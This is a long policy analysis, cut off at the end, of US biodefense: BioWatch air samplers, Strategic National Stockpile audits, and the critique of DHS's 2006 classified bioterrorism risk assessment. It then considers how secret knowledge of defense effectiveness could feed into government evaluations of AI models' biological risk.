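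Mauroni, who has followed the government's preparations for two decades, writes that BioWatch stagnated because DHS lacked the means to adequately test the better equipment that companies proposed, and Congress would not pay for improvements. He adds that nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a flawed system that might one day have detected an attack. This is one analyst's recollection, but it fits GAO's findings about testing, and it would explain how the program has lasted 23 years without anyone having to show that it works.

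FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that leaders of the department's science directorate said on September 22, 2026, that biosurveillance was now one of their three main priorities and that they would be "making large investments". They plan more test sites, new staff and partnerships with industry. David Alexander, one of the leaders, said that no single technology would solve the problem. The article mentions neither BioWatch nor BD21.

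The directorate has also started a contest for AI software that can find signs of biological threats in genetic data from the environment. It offers nearly $1 million in prizes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026), and Newsroom America relayed the department's announcement of eight finalists on November 17. In the last stage, the organizers will run a blinded validation, in which competitors do not know the right answers. The contest therefore has a standard for success that the organizers set beforehand, which the early BioWatch tests lacked. But it tests only software, so good results would not show whether samplers in a real city would collect the right material.

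### What this ignorance does to an estimate

The importance of knowing how well BioWatch works depends on what happens after a warning. It mattered little in the earlier invented example of layered defenses, because workers could get drugs to only half the people who needed them. Defense effectiveness was 0.32 with useless samplers and 0.40 with perfect ones.

If an early warning from the samplers lets workers reach 80 percent of people instead of half, defense effectiveness rises to 0.64 with perfect samplers. Only 36 percent of the harm then gets through, compared with 68 percent if the samplers are useless. Marginal harm from an AI system would be almost twice as high with useless samplers as with perfect ones, as long as the system did not change the defenses.

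GAO found the same problem when it reviewed the case for faster detectors. It concluded that it was uncertain how many lives they could save, because that depended on how quickly people responded to a detection, which was largely outside the department's control. Even an analyst with complete secret information on the samplers would not know how much sooner a city would act on their warning.

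## Stockpiles and emergency response: public findings and withheld details

An early warning saves lives only if there are drugs to give people and workers to hand them out. The public knows more about these later defenses than about air samplers, because auditors have repeatedly examined the stockpile and COVID-19 publicly tested the whole response. The public mostly learns that the defenses fall short of what planners want, but rarely by how much or against which threats.

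### How officials decide what to stockpile

After federal officials decide that a threat requires a medical countermeasure, they must decide how much of it the Strategic National Stockpile should hold. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how HHS planned purchases for fiscal years 2015 to 2019.

Specialists from several agencies recommended types and quantities of countermeasures. They based the quantities on threat assessments and particular scenarios, including how many people would need treatment. They also ranked the products on five weighted criteria: how critical a product was in an emergency, how many other threats it would help with, how well it worked, how hard it was to maintain, and how easily people could use it.

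An annual review then compared the recommended quantities with the stock on hand and listed ways to close the gaps. Stockpile officials turned the review into a spending plan, and senior HHS officials set its priorities. If Congress provided less than HHS had requested, officials revised the plan again. Because budgets take a long time to prepare, each review guided purchases about three years ahead. The 2016 review, for example, guided purchases in fiscal year 2019.

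The public can follow this procedure without seeing the most important numbers. GAO gave officials a sensitive version of its audit in August 2022 and published another in October. The public version omits the recommended quantities because HHS considered some details of the stock sensitive. Appropriations and total spending are public.

Even someone who knew the quantities would not know how many people the stockpile could protect, because a recommended quantity is a planning goal for a particular scenario. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials recommend enough of a drug for a million people and the stockpile holds half of that. This would be more than enough if an attack exposed 200,000 people, but if it exposed two million, even the full recommended quantity would cover only half of them. "Half the recommended quantity" is therefore not an estimate of defense effectiveness.

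### Most of the right products, too little of many

GAO compared the July 2021 stockpile with the recommendations of the 2016 review, the last one completed before officials reorganized the expert group. The stockpile held most of the recommended types of countermeasure but had not reached the recommended quantity for most of them. It lacked a few types because nobody had yet identified or developed a suitable product.

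HHS officials attributed the gaps in quantity to their budget. One said meeting every recommendation would cost billions of dollars a year more than the stockpile received. For fiscal year 2022, officials estimated that they needed $1.8 billion just to maintain existing stocks and buy new products coming out of federally funded development, but Congress provided $845 million.

But over the previous decade, Congress had given the stockpile about as much as presidents asked for. Officials told GAO that the requests did not always reflect what the stockpile needed, because it competed with other HHS programs. The gaps therefore came partly from executive branch decisions made before Congress saw a budget.

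From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, HHS committed $4.8 billion to countermeasures for the stockpile, not counting COVID-19 relief funds. About three quarters of this went to products for two threats. HHS committed another $1.6 billion to storage, transport, staff and other costs.

This spending is a poor guide to where the gaps are. Officials have to replace expired stocks before they can add anything new. They also buy some products partly to keep a factory running, since the government is the main customer. Four such products, all from one manufacturer, accounted for $1.7 billion, more than a third of the total. A threat can also receive little money because there is little to buy.

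The recommended quantities also have problems. HHS resumed its reviews in 2020 and 2021 with a shortened procedure that made little use of the expert group. The 2020 review raised the recommended quantities for three types of countermeasure, and the 2021 review returned them to the 2016 figures. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that the changes had no clear rationale. In both reviews, HHS assumed that money and manufacturing capacity were unlimited and proposed closing all gaps without ranking them, and it had never estimated the full cost.

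Someone with access to the secret reviews in 2022 would therefore have known the size of each gap but not which gaps HHS considered most dangerous. At least some of the targets had also changed for reasons that other government experts could not follow.

### Since the 2022 audit

The reviews have improved, and GAO has marked all three recommendations from its audit as implemented. HHS sent Congress new reviews in May 2023 and March 2024 that ranked threats and products, compared stocks with the recommended quantities, and showed what current funding could buy or maintain. In June 2024 it adopted new written procedures. Legislators and their staff now have a much better account of the gaps than they had at the time of the audit, but GAO's public summary gives no figures and does not show whether the gaps have shrunk.

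HHS committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief funds in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 to supplies that went into the stockpile, more than it committed to countermeasures from all other funds from fiscal year 2015 to 2021. Most of this paid for ventilators and protective equipment. For these supplies, GAO published exact counts at several dates beside the government's goals, so readers can see how large any shortfall is and whether it is growing or shrinking. GAO withheld the quantities in the regular reviews, which cover deliberate threats. Outsiders therefore know much more about the supplies needed in a pandemic than about those needed after an attack with an organism that does not spread between people.

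Recent audits by the HHS Office of Inspector General examined security and inventory records at individual warehouses, identified only by letter. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of HHS that runs the stockpile. *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security Over Stockpile Site A* found adequate security but some discrepancies in the inventory. At another site, *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025) found both adequate. These results suggest that officials can broadly trust their own counts, which makes the secret figures more useful, but accurate records do not mean that a warehouse holds enough.

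States also bought and kept large amounts of medical supplies during the pandemic, so the country may be better supplied than federal stockpile figures imply. State and federal officials warned that limited funding could make these state stocks hard to maintain.

### What happened when states asked for supplies

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), a separate audit, examined how well the system for requesting and delivering supplies had worked. GAO surveyed the health departments of all 62 jurisdictions that can draw on the stockpile (the states, four large local governments, and eight territories and associated states), and all of them replied.

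Secrecy about quantities made planning harder for some jurisdictions. Officials from one said they had asked for an item early in the pandemic and learned that their request equaled the stockpile's entire supply. They described planning as a "guessing game". In the survey, 79 percent of jurisdictions said they understood enough about the stock to plan a response, and 16 percent said they did not. Stockpile officials have since put a list of products, arranged by threat and type, on a secure website for jurisdictions. They remain cautious about sharing quantities because they fear the information could reach adversaries and reveal weaknesses.

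The local officials who would hand out the drugs may not know how much they would receive. Although they know more than the public, they know little more about quantities than an outside analyst does.

Jurisdictions had different problems in the COVID-19 pandemic and in the much smaller mpox outbreak of 2022 and 2023. The table combines GAO's figures with others from the same survey in Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?*

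| Problem that jurisdictions reported | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know whom to contact to request supplies | 24% | 38% |
| Requests did not follow the written guidance | 35% | 30% |
| Deliveries did not follow the written guidance | 42% | 27% |

Deliveries went better in the smaller emergency, but more jurisdictions were unsure whom to ask. HHS had moved the stockpile from CDC to ASPR in 2018, and the two agencies had no formal agreement on who did what. The main guidance dated from 2014 and still named CDC as the agency in charge. HHS had set up an office to work with jurisdictions, but by January 2024 it had filled fewer than half of the vacancies there.

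Tribal governments can request supplies through the Indian Health Service or a state. A federal law passed at the end of 2022 also requires HHS to make the stockpile directly available to tribes in public health emergencies. GAO found that tribes had concerns about requesting and receiving supplies, and that HHS had not assessed the obstacles they faced. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations on all these points and, according to Government Executive, said it had already carried out the one on tribes.

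The survey measures whether officials understood the procedures, not whether patients received drugs in time. A health department can be confused about an email address and still get its shipment the next day, and a shipment handled without error can still arrive too late. The results are good evidence that the system is hard for officials to use, but they cannot be converted into a share of lives saved.

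### What real emergencies and exercises can test

COVID-19 is the largest test the stockpile has had. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS OIG, 2023) examines the first six months of 2020. The stockpile followed its procedures and distributed what it had, but it could not meet demand. The auditors attributed this to factors outside its control, such as reliance on foreign manufacturers, funding that had not kept pace with its duties, and plans focused on influenza and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All six of the report's recommendations were still on a federal list of open audit recommendations, according to HHS OIG's entry there.

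The audit does not show that the stockpile would fail in the same way after an attack. Supplies ran out partly because planners had prepared for other emergencies, and ASPR officials told GAO that the stockpile had never been meant to supply every state through a long national crisis. The stock might be large enough for an attack on one city with an organism that planners had in mind. The mpox response gives some support to this, because officials could use smallpox vaccine that they already held.

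Other features of an attack would make it harder to respond to than a pandemic. Natural outbreaks usually build over weeks, which gives officials time to correct mistakes, and the stockpile's influenza plan sends out supplies in three phases over 28 days. A large airborne release could expose all its victims within hours. Officials would also have to work out who had been exposed, and might have to hold supplies back in case the attacker struck again. The attacker might also have chosen an organism because the drugs against it were poor or scarce.

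| | COVID-19 | A single large airborne attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where people need supplies | Everywhere at once | Probably one region at first |
| Time to correct mistakes | Weeks or months | Possibly days |
| Who or what determines the threat | Nature | The attacker |
| Main pressure on supplies | Total national stock | Speed of local distribution |

The 2001 anthrax letters are the only deliberate attack in the stockpile's history that resembles this case. The stockpile supplied preventive medicine, which showed that officials could get drugs to people after an attack. However, the letters killed five people, so the response is weak evidence of whether the same system could treat hundreds of thousands.

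Exercises can imitate an attack more closely, but they test the plan officials expect to follow. In August 2019, 12 states, 74 local health departments and 15 tribal nations and pueblos took part in Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise that simulated a pandemic of a new strain of bird flu. GAO notes that the simulated conditions were much like those of COVID-19, which reached the United States about five months later.

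Jurisdictions had also trained for a system that distributed scarce supplies in proportion to population, and HHS used it at first in 2020. The government then put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge, and FEMA-led task forces took over requests and allocation. Some jurisdictions did not know the new process. Still, one survey respondent called joint exercises with the stockpile crucial to its COVID-19 response. But even an analyst who had read every report on the earlier exercises would have been judging a procedure that the government dropped within months of the first cases.

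### A shortfall that HHS has not measured

Officials know the size of the stockpile shortfall and keep it secret, but HHS has no such figure for much of the emergency response. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the department does not collect or analyze information on whether states and localities have the 15 public health and four health care capabilities that it considers necessary for an effective response. One of these capabilities is arranging medical care for hundreds or thousands of people in an emergency.

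HHS used to collect some of this information. Under funding rules from 2019, jurisdictions rated themselves on each capability every year and listed the barriers they faced. HHS dropped the ratings in its 2024 rules to reduce paperwork. CDC officials also said such information is hard to standardize because jurisdictions face different threats. HHS now checks whether jurisdictions complete the activities it pays for, such as writing plans and holding exercises. In fiscal year 2024, it awarded them almost $900 million for this work.

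A jurisdiction can complete an exercise and still perform poorly in it. Jurisdictions send HHS reports on what went wrong in exercises and real emergencies, and GAO suggested using them to judge capabilities. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, already collects yearly reports on general emergency capabilities such as search and rescue, so the federal government has some information. But an analyst could not use the old self-ratings or a collection of separate reports to work out how many people a city could treat in two days.

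HHS agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations. Two of them, which GAO marked as priorities, ask HHS to collect and analyze this information. GAO listed all five as open and expected a formal reply from HHS in the summer of 2026.

### Whether an estimate needs more than the direction

The public record supports the claim that defenses fall short of the government's own goals. An estimator who had assumed that the stockpile held everything planners wanted should therefore lower their figure for defense effectiveness. But those who based their figure on death tolls from natural epidemics, as Righetti did, have no clear reason to lower it, because those tolls already reflect shortages.

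The direction is most useful for ruling out very strong defenses. In the earlier example of a restriction that caused little inconvenience, officials would have changed their minds only if defenses averted more than 95 percent of the harm. That would require nearly every layer of defense to work for nearly everyone. The audits make this very hard to believe for a large attack, though it is possible for a small one if the relevant stockpile happens to be full. For the more burdensome restriction, the threshold was 60 percent, and the public findings are consistent with values above or below it.

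A shortfall in the stockpile matters less if another layer of defense is weaker. In the earlier example of layered defenses, workers reached half of the people who needed drugs, and defense effectiveness was 0.36. The table shows what happens if the stockpile covers only some of the people who need drugs, assuming that AI does not change the defenses.

| Share of people the stock could cover | Share workers could reach | Defense effectiveness | Marginal harm compared with a full stock |
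|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.36 | Same |
| 70% | 50% | 0.36 | Same |
| 40% | 50% | 0.29 | 11% higher |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 56% higher |
| 100% | 90% | 0.65 | Same |
| 70% | 90% | 0.50 | 41% higher |
| 0% | 90% | 0 | 184% higher |

In an invented example, having stock for only 70 percent of people makes no difference when workers can reach only half of them, but it raises marginal harm by about two fifths when workers can reach 90 percent. The same pattern holds whenever the scarcer of stock and delivery capacity limits how many people are protected, so better local distribution makes the secret stockpile figure more important.

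Knowing which threats the shortfall affects would be more useful to a developer than knowing its overall size, because the developer could then tighten safeguards on the matching topics. Officials also have the strongest reason to withhold this kind of information. An estimator does not need it to calculate the average harm from a model that helps equally with every kind of attack, provided that the average figure for defenses is about right.

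Access to the secret reviews would therefore improve an analyst's knowledge of only one side of the comparison in the table. The analyst could learn, for example, that the stock covers 70 percent of the people in the planning scenario. To find out whether that coverage matters, the analyst would also need to know how many people local workers could reach in time, and HHS does not collect the information needed to determine this.

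## What risk assessments made with classified access have shown

The US government has tried to turn secret facts about attackers and defenses into a sound estimate of biological risk, which people with security clearances should be able to do if classified knowledge is what outsiders need. A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. DHS finished the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and classified the report as Secret. Intelligence analysts contributed, and the models covered the stages from an attacker's first decision to the treatment of victims. An outside committee that DHS allowed to read the report advised the government not to base decisions on it.

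### How the assessment worked

DHS borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. Analysts drew an event tree, a diagram in which each step can turn out in several ways and each outcome leads to the next step. The tree had 17 steps, most of them choices by the attacker. The others were chances for the authorities to intervene, and the last was whether they detected the event and responded.

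Experts, mostly from Battelle, the contractor that built the assessment, supplied a probability for each outcome. Multiplying the probabilities along one route through the tree gave the probability of that scenario, typically about one in ten billion. Separate models estimated how many people would die, allowing for medical treatment. DHS multiplied each scenario's probability by its deaths and added up the results for each biological agent. It repeated the calculation 500 times with different probabilities to reflect the experts' uncertainty.

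The tree supplied N × P in the earlier formula and the other models supplied H × (1 − d), although the tree also included detection. The main result was a ranking of 28 agents by risk, which officials could use to set priorities for research and countermeasures.

### Attackers treated as chance events

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the work at the request of DHS and published its final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, in 2008.

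The committee objected mainly to how DHS modeled attackers' choices. DHS had asked experts to state the probability of each choice in advance. The committee argued that a model should instead calculate these choices from the attackers' goals and the defenses in place, because attackers, unlike floods, respond to defenses. Under DHS's method, if scientists discovered that an organism was much deadlier than they had thought, the estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that an attacker would choose it would stay the same.

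The same problem arises when defenses change, because a model with fixed probabilities leaves out attackers who switch to whatever the defenses handle badly.

In its detailed reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected to the committee's alternative models, in which the attacker picks whatever does the most harm. DHS argued that terrorists were unlikely to predict the consequences of an attack reliably, since even the US government could not always do so after a decade of modeling. Analysts would instead need to know what attackers believe would happen, which DHS said is even harder to find out than what attackers do.

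DHS had a good point about the alternatives, which the committee itself expected to give a conservative estimate. But DHS's reply did not solve the problem of fixed probabilities, because analysts' 2006 judgments would not change when a city improved its defenses. Classified information still had the most to offer in estimating these probabilities, since intelligence agencies had some evidence of what terrorists had actually done.

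One of the critics' arguments was weak. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the committee, argued that the method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied several small probabilities together. Almost any detailed plot looks improbable beforehand, but an event tree adds up a very large number of them.

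### More detail than the data could support

For contagious diseases, the National Research Council committee examined models that move people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. These models need figures for how quickly people pass from one group to the next. The committee found that some of the data needed did not exist, and that the evidence did not justify so much detail for any agent on the list. Parnell and colleagues wrote that such detail created an illusion of precision. Access to secret files would help only if someone had collected the missing data and kept them secret.

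DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The committee had seen a February 2007 presentation on plans for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment had used this kind of model for only six of the 28 agents, with values drawn from more than 2,800 articles. DHS also traced some of the criticism to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor who had written that he had "only an hour's exposure to the work". In the published review, the committee thanks him for letting it paraphrase his remarks.

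These complaints are serious, and a reader without the assessment can't fully settle them. Parnell and colleagues argued that the changes DHS made in 2008 would not have altered the committee's findings. DHS also complained that the committee had almost ignored a simpler analysis, which confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the main ranking. That agreement is reassuring only if the two analyses did not rely on the same judgments.

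### Results that could not show how strong defenses were

DHS presented each agent's risk as a share of the total risk from all agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks with one of two agents cause an average of 30 deaths a year and attacks with the other cause 10. Their shares are 75 and 25 percent. If better defenses cut the deaths from both by two thirds, the shares stay the same.

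The National Research Council committee made this point with an imaginary breakthrough. It supposed that the United States developed a cheap and reliable alarm for biological agents, taught people to shelter when it sounded, and imposed effective quarantines, so that expected harm from every agent fell to a third. Not one of the published shares in the 2006 report would have changed. (They were published only to people with clearances, since DHS had classified them.)

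Someone asking about defense effectiveness needs the reverse. The factor 1 − d cancels from the shares, just as it does from an uplift ratio, so a cleared analyst would not have found the strength of the defenses in the headline results and would have had to look at the models behind them.

The committee complained that no one could reproduce or independently check the results because DHS had not disclosed the number it divided them by. DHS replied that it had explained the procedure, which was to divide by the total. Both statements can be true, because explaining the procedure does not disclose the total. DHS added that its customers, including the White House Homeland Security Council, wanted relative risk, and that removing the division would take the "push of a button". A ranking may well be enough for choosing which threat deserves more research money.

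### A wrong formula

Some of the faults were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong formula for the expected number of successful attacks. The assessment allowed for an attacker who succeeds once and tries again. If each further attack succeeds with probability q, and the attacker stops at the first failure, the expected number is 1 ÷ (1 − q), or 10 when q is 0.9. The DHS report used 1 + q ÷ (1 + q)², which gives about 1.25.

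Committee members pointed out the mistake on a visit to Battelle in October 2006. The first answer was about eight times too low. The contractor later offered a corrected formula, 1 + q ÷ (1 − q)², which gives 91, about nine times too high.

DHS called the original mistake typographical and said it was the only real mathematical error the committee had found. It said the error did not affect the results because it changed every agent's risk by the same factor and so canceled out when DHS divided by the total. Even in absolute terms, DHS said, the error would have changed the risk by a factor of two. The committee had chosen 0.9 as an illustration, and the error is much smaller when q is low (under 3 percent when q is 0.1), so the committee's and DHS's accounts are compatible. But dividing by the total also made the results impossible to check, and anyone who had calculated absolute figures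 would have brought the error back.

### Who was able to check the work

The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), based on two days of briefings, was fairly mild. DHS quoted it as calling the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it reached its later, harsher verdict after receiving the full report and holding more meetings. DHS disputed this because its records showed that it had sent the full report to the committee's chair in October 2006, before the interim findings appeared. If the committee's account is right, outside reviewers who get only a briefing may approve work that they would reject after reading it.

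Secrecy also weakened the independent review of the committee's work. The National Research Council sends its drafts to independent reviewers, but DHS pointed out that these reviewers could not read the classified assessment and had to rely on the committee's description of it. DHS, which could read both documents, received the draft review in January 2008 to check that it contained nothing secret, and used the occasion to prepare its rebuttal. According to the National Research Council (2008), the committee then revised a few statements that readers might have misinterpreted.

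The pool of people qualified to judge a dispute of this kind was also small. To support its reply, DHS commissioned a poll of risk specialists, who considered its use of event trees reasonable or at least open to debate. The DHS attachments name Vicki Bier and John Garrick among the specialists. Bier had also reviewed the committee's draft, and Garrick had overseen that review. Taking part in both the review and the poll was not contradictory, because the National Research Council does not ask its reviewers to endorse a report's conclusions.

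The committee asked DHS to document the mathematics and the sources of all its data well enough for scientific peer review, and to appoint an independent panel of senior advisers. In October 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. It had already added indirect economic effects and damage to agriculture and the environment to the 2008 version, and starting in fiscal year 2009 it planned to explore other ways of modeling attackers.

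Two years later, a wider National Academies review of risk analysis at DHS found that it was not always clear whether the department's leaders fully understood the scientific objections to the bioterrorism assessment, or how to use its results. The review also found that DHS had few specialists in risk analysis and that some of its contractors' models were proprietary. Commercial secrecy can therefore prevent even people with the right clearances from checking a model.

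### What access could not supply

In 2009, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported on whether the United States could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks, including those with weapons of mass destruction. According to *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009), the panel found that the data were too sparse for reliable models and that nobody can test a model of events that have never happened. It concluded that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon."

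This applies to analysts inside and outside government. JASON did see some value in assuming that rare events are related to more frequent ones that researchers can observe. Righetti makes a similar assumption in using records of other rare crimes. The objection is also much weaker for the parts of a model that people can test, such as a detector's sensitivity or a drug's effect in animals.

In the 2006 assessment, DHS listed "event detection and response" as one of three critical gaps in knowledge. DHS made this judgment with access to intelligence and the national laboratories, and it is consistent with GAO's later finding that the department had never set performance requirements for BioWatch.

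The table separates the faults that more secret information might have cured from those that outside readers could have caught.

| Fault | Would more secret information have cured it? | Could outside reviewers have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| No large attacks against which to test the model | No | Yes, but they could not have fixed it |
| Fixed probabilities for an attacker's choices | Only in part, through better intelligence | Yes |
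| Disease models more detailed than the data | Only if unpublished data existed | Yes |
| Results given only as shares of a total | No | Yes |
| Wrong formula for repeated attacks | No | Yes |

The "outside reviewers" were people from outside DHS who were allowed to read the assessment. Members of the public could not have found the wrong formula because they couldn't see the document. The precedent therefore supports letting critics, as well as the people who build the model, read the full documents, rather than leaving secret information out of the work.

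### How far the precedent applies to AI

The assessment estimated the risk of bioterrorism at the time, whereas an estimate of AI's effect is about how much AI changes that risk. JASON's objection is weaker against a measured uplift ratio than against a forecast of attacks, because the baseline number of attempts cancels out of the ratio and researchers can test at least part of the ratio in trials.

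If the estimate of harm without AI is ten times too high, the estimate of marginal harm will also be ten times too high, no matter how good the trials were.

Reporting risk as shares would work less well for assessing AI than it did for its original purpose. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so an AI system that tripled the risk of every kind of attack would leave the ranking unchanged. Cleared analysts could run such a model with and without higher probabilities at the steps where AI helps, but they would have to compare absolute totals to see how much AI raised the risk.

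Fixed probabilities would also be a problem because an AI system might change which attack people choose as well as how often they succeed. Experts would have to guess at that change too, and they would have no more reason to trust their guesses than the virologists had in the laboratory trial.

The precedent is also about 20 years old, and DHS may have corrected many of these faults since, but outsiders have little way to find out. In 2022 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency took part in a workshop on anticipating rare events such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The agency withheld the full proceedings as classified, and the public version, the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), is a summary.

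## Ways to use secret knowledge of defenses in judging AI models

Secret test results and stockpile figures can improve a judgment about an AI model only if the people allowed to read them pass something on to whoever decides what to do with the model. Passing on less lowers the risk of exposing a weakness but makes it harder for anyone else to notice a mistake. Officials could manage this tradeoff in four main ways.

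| Arrangement | Who reads the secret material | What everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| Government assessment | Government staff with clearances, who also test the model | A conclusion about the model |
| Cleared panel | Outside specialists with clearances, who review the developer's estimate | The answer to an agreed question |
| Official range | The agencies that run the defenses | A low and a high value for defense effectiveness (d), without the reasons |
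| Report in two versions | Cleared readers, including some legislators | A public version without the sensitive details |

### How the arrangements compare

A government assessment could be the most accurate, because one team could combine tests of the model with intelligence on attackers and results from detectors and drug trials. The team would need staff from the departments that run the defenses, since intelligence officers and AI specialists alone would have to guess at d much as outsiders do. Leaks are least likely with this approach, because few people handle the material and they share only a conclusion. But a developer who disagrees with the conclusion would see no figure or argument to dispute.

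A cleared panel starts from an estimate that the developer has written and can publish, so anyone can criticize the formula, the laboratory trials and the assumptions about attackers. Only the check on defenses stays secret. Panel members are also more likely than the estimate's writers to find its mistakes, as the National Research Council committee did with the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. But more people hold the secrets than in a government assessment, and the panel reveals a little more secret information with each question it answers.

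An official range is the easiest for outsiders to use because they can put it straight into their own calculations, but it may be too wide to help. With the invented figures used earlier, a range for d of 0.2 to 0.8 puts marginal harm between 40 and 160 deaths a year. Separate ranges for each kind of attack would be more accurate, but an attacker could compare them to see which threats the defenses handle worst. An attacker would also learn that something had gone wrong if the range for one threat fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.3–0.5.

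Officials could reduce this danger by sorting threats into a few large groups and publishing only broad bands, such as "below 0.3", "0.3 to 0.7" and "above 0.7". A change would then show only when a value crossed a boundary. But the middle band still leaves marginal harm anywhere from 60 to 140 deaths a year, so this protection makes the estimate less precise. Officials could instead give developers narrower ranges in confidence, but then other researchers could not use them. No US agency is known to have published such a range.

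A report with public and classified versions is the easiest arrangement to challenge, because the public version can describe the method and cleared legislators can compare it with the full text. Government auditors already report on the stockpile this way. The report's accuracy depends on the team that writes the classified version, and someone has to judge which details are safe to publish, both alone and combined with what is already public. Officials could also combine this arrangement with any of the others, for example by having a cleared panel publish its method and answer while keeping its reasoning classified.

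### What exists in late 2026

The US government tests AI models, but no public description of the tests mentions knowledge of how well defenses work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and their agreements with it allow testing in classified settings. The administration has since renamed the center, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

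Specialists from other agencies take part through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the group, it listed chemical and biological security among the group's subjects. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The group had expanded by May 2026.

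Some of these people could bring knowledge of defenses to the tests, since Homeland Security runs BioWatch. The National Institutes of Health is part of HHS but does not manage the stockpile. The announcements describe measuring what models can do and the risks they create, but do not mention detector results, stockpile quantities or distribution exercises. The agreements with companies might cover these subjects, but *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

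Outsiders have also stopped getting assessments from the center. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that officials had told the center to stop publishing them while agencies carried out a new executive order. The center kept testing internally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that in November 2026 the center was still not publishing and had no permanent leader, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

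The center's findings also don't necessarily affect decisions. The government blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026, days after the center seems to have tested one of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened, and that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. Better information about defenses would change little under those conditions.

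The executive order, number 14409, set up a separate classified process for advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses a secret threshold, and companies may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order's test does not cover biology, though the framework that implements the order is confidential and could go further. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether they had taken part. In November, a White House office declined to produce key documents despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

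The cyber process is still the closest precedent for judging models against secret defenses. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If she is right, the benchmark already reflects some knowledge of defenses. A biological equivalent would be harder to build, because defenders can test a cyberattack on a copy of a network but cannot release a pathogen in a city.

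Outside auditors have a different job under the White House accord of September 2026. Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to monitor their models for biosecurity and other risks and to have an independent auditor or evaluator check the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". "Detection" here means the companies' systems for catching problems with their models, not air samplers or disease surveillance.

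An auditor could therefore do everything the accord asks without judging how well defenses work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The published terms do not mention security clearances or classified information. Belfer Center research proposes a stricter system in which the government would license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on AI models, using federal technical standards. That would make audits more consistent, but auditors would still need access to defense information to check an estimate of deaths.

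In October 2026 President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Director of National Intelligence leads it with three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. This gives the force good access to secrets about attackers, but none of the four runs the stockpile or BioWatch.

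The best-known proposal for a two-way exchange, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), repeats the call for threat information to reach developers and recommends that agencies have access to advanced models. But it too does not suggest that agencies share how well the defenses work. Some threat information already comes from companies. CBS News reported that Anthropic had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

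The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has six times as much money as its American counterpart by Transformer's figures, and eight times as much by those of ABC News. It also works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Its access to American models has become less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* cites a report that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release earlier that month. These accounts do not describe what, if anything, the institute's evaluators learn about British biodefense.

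### One question for a cleared panel

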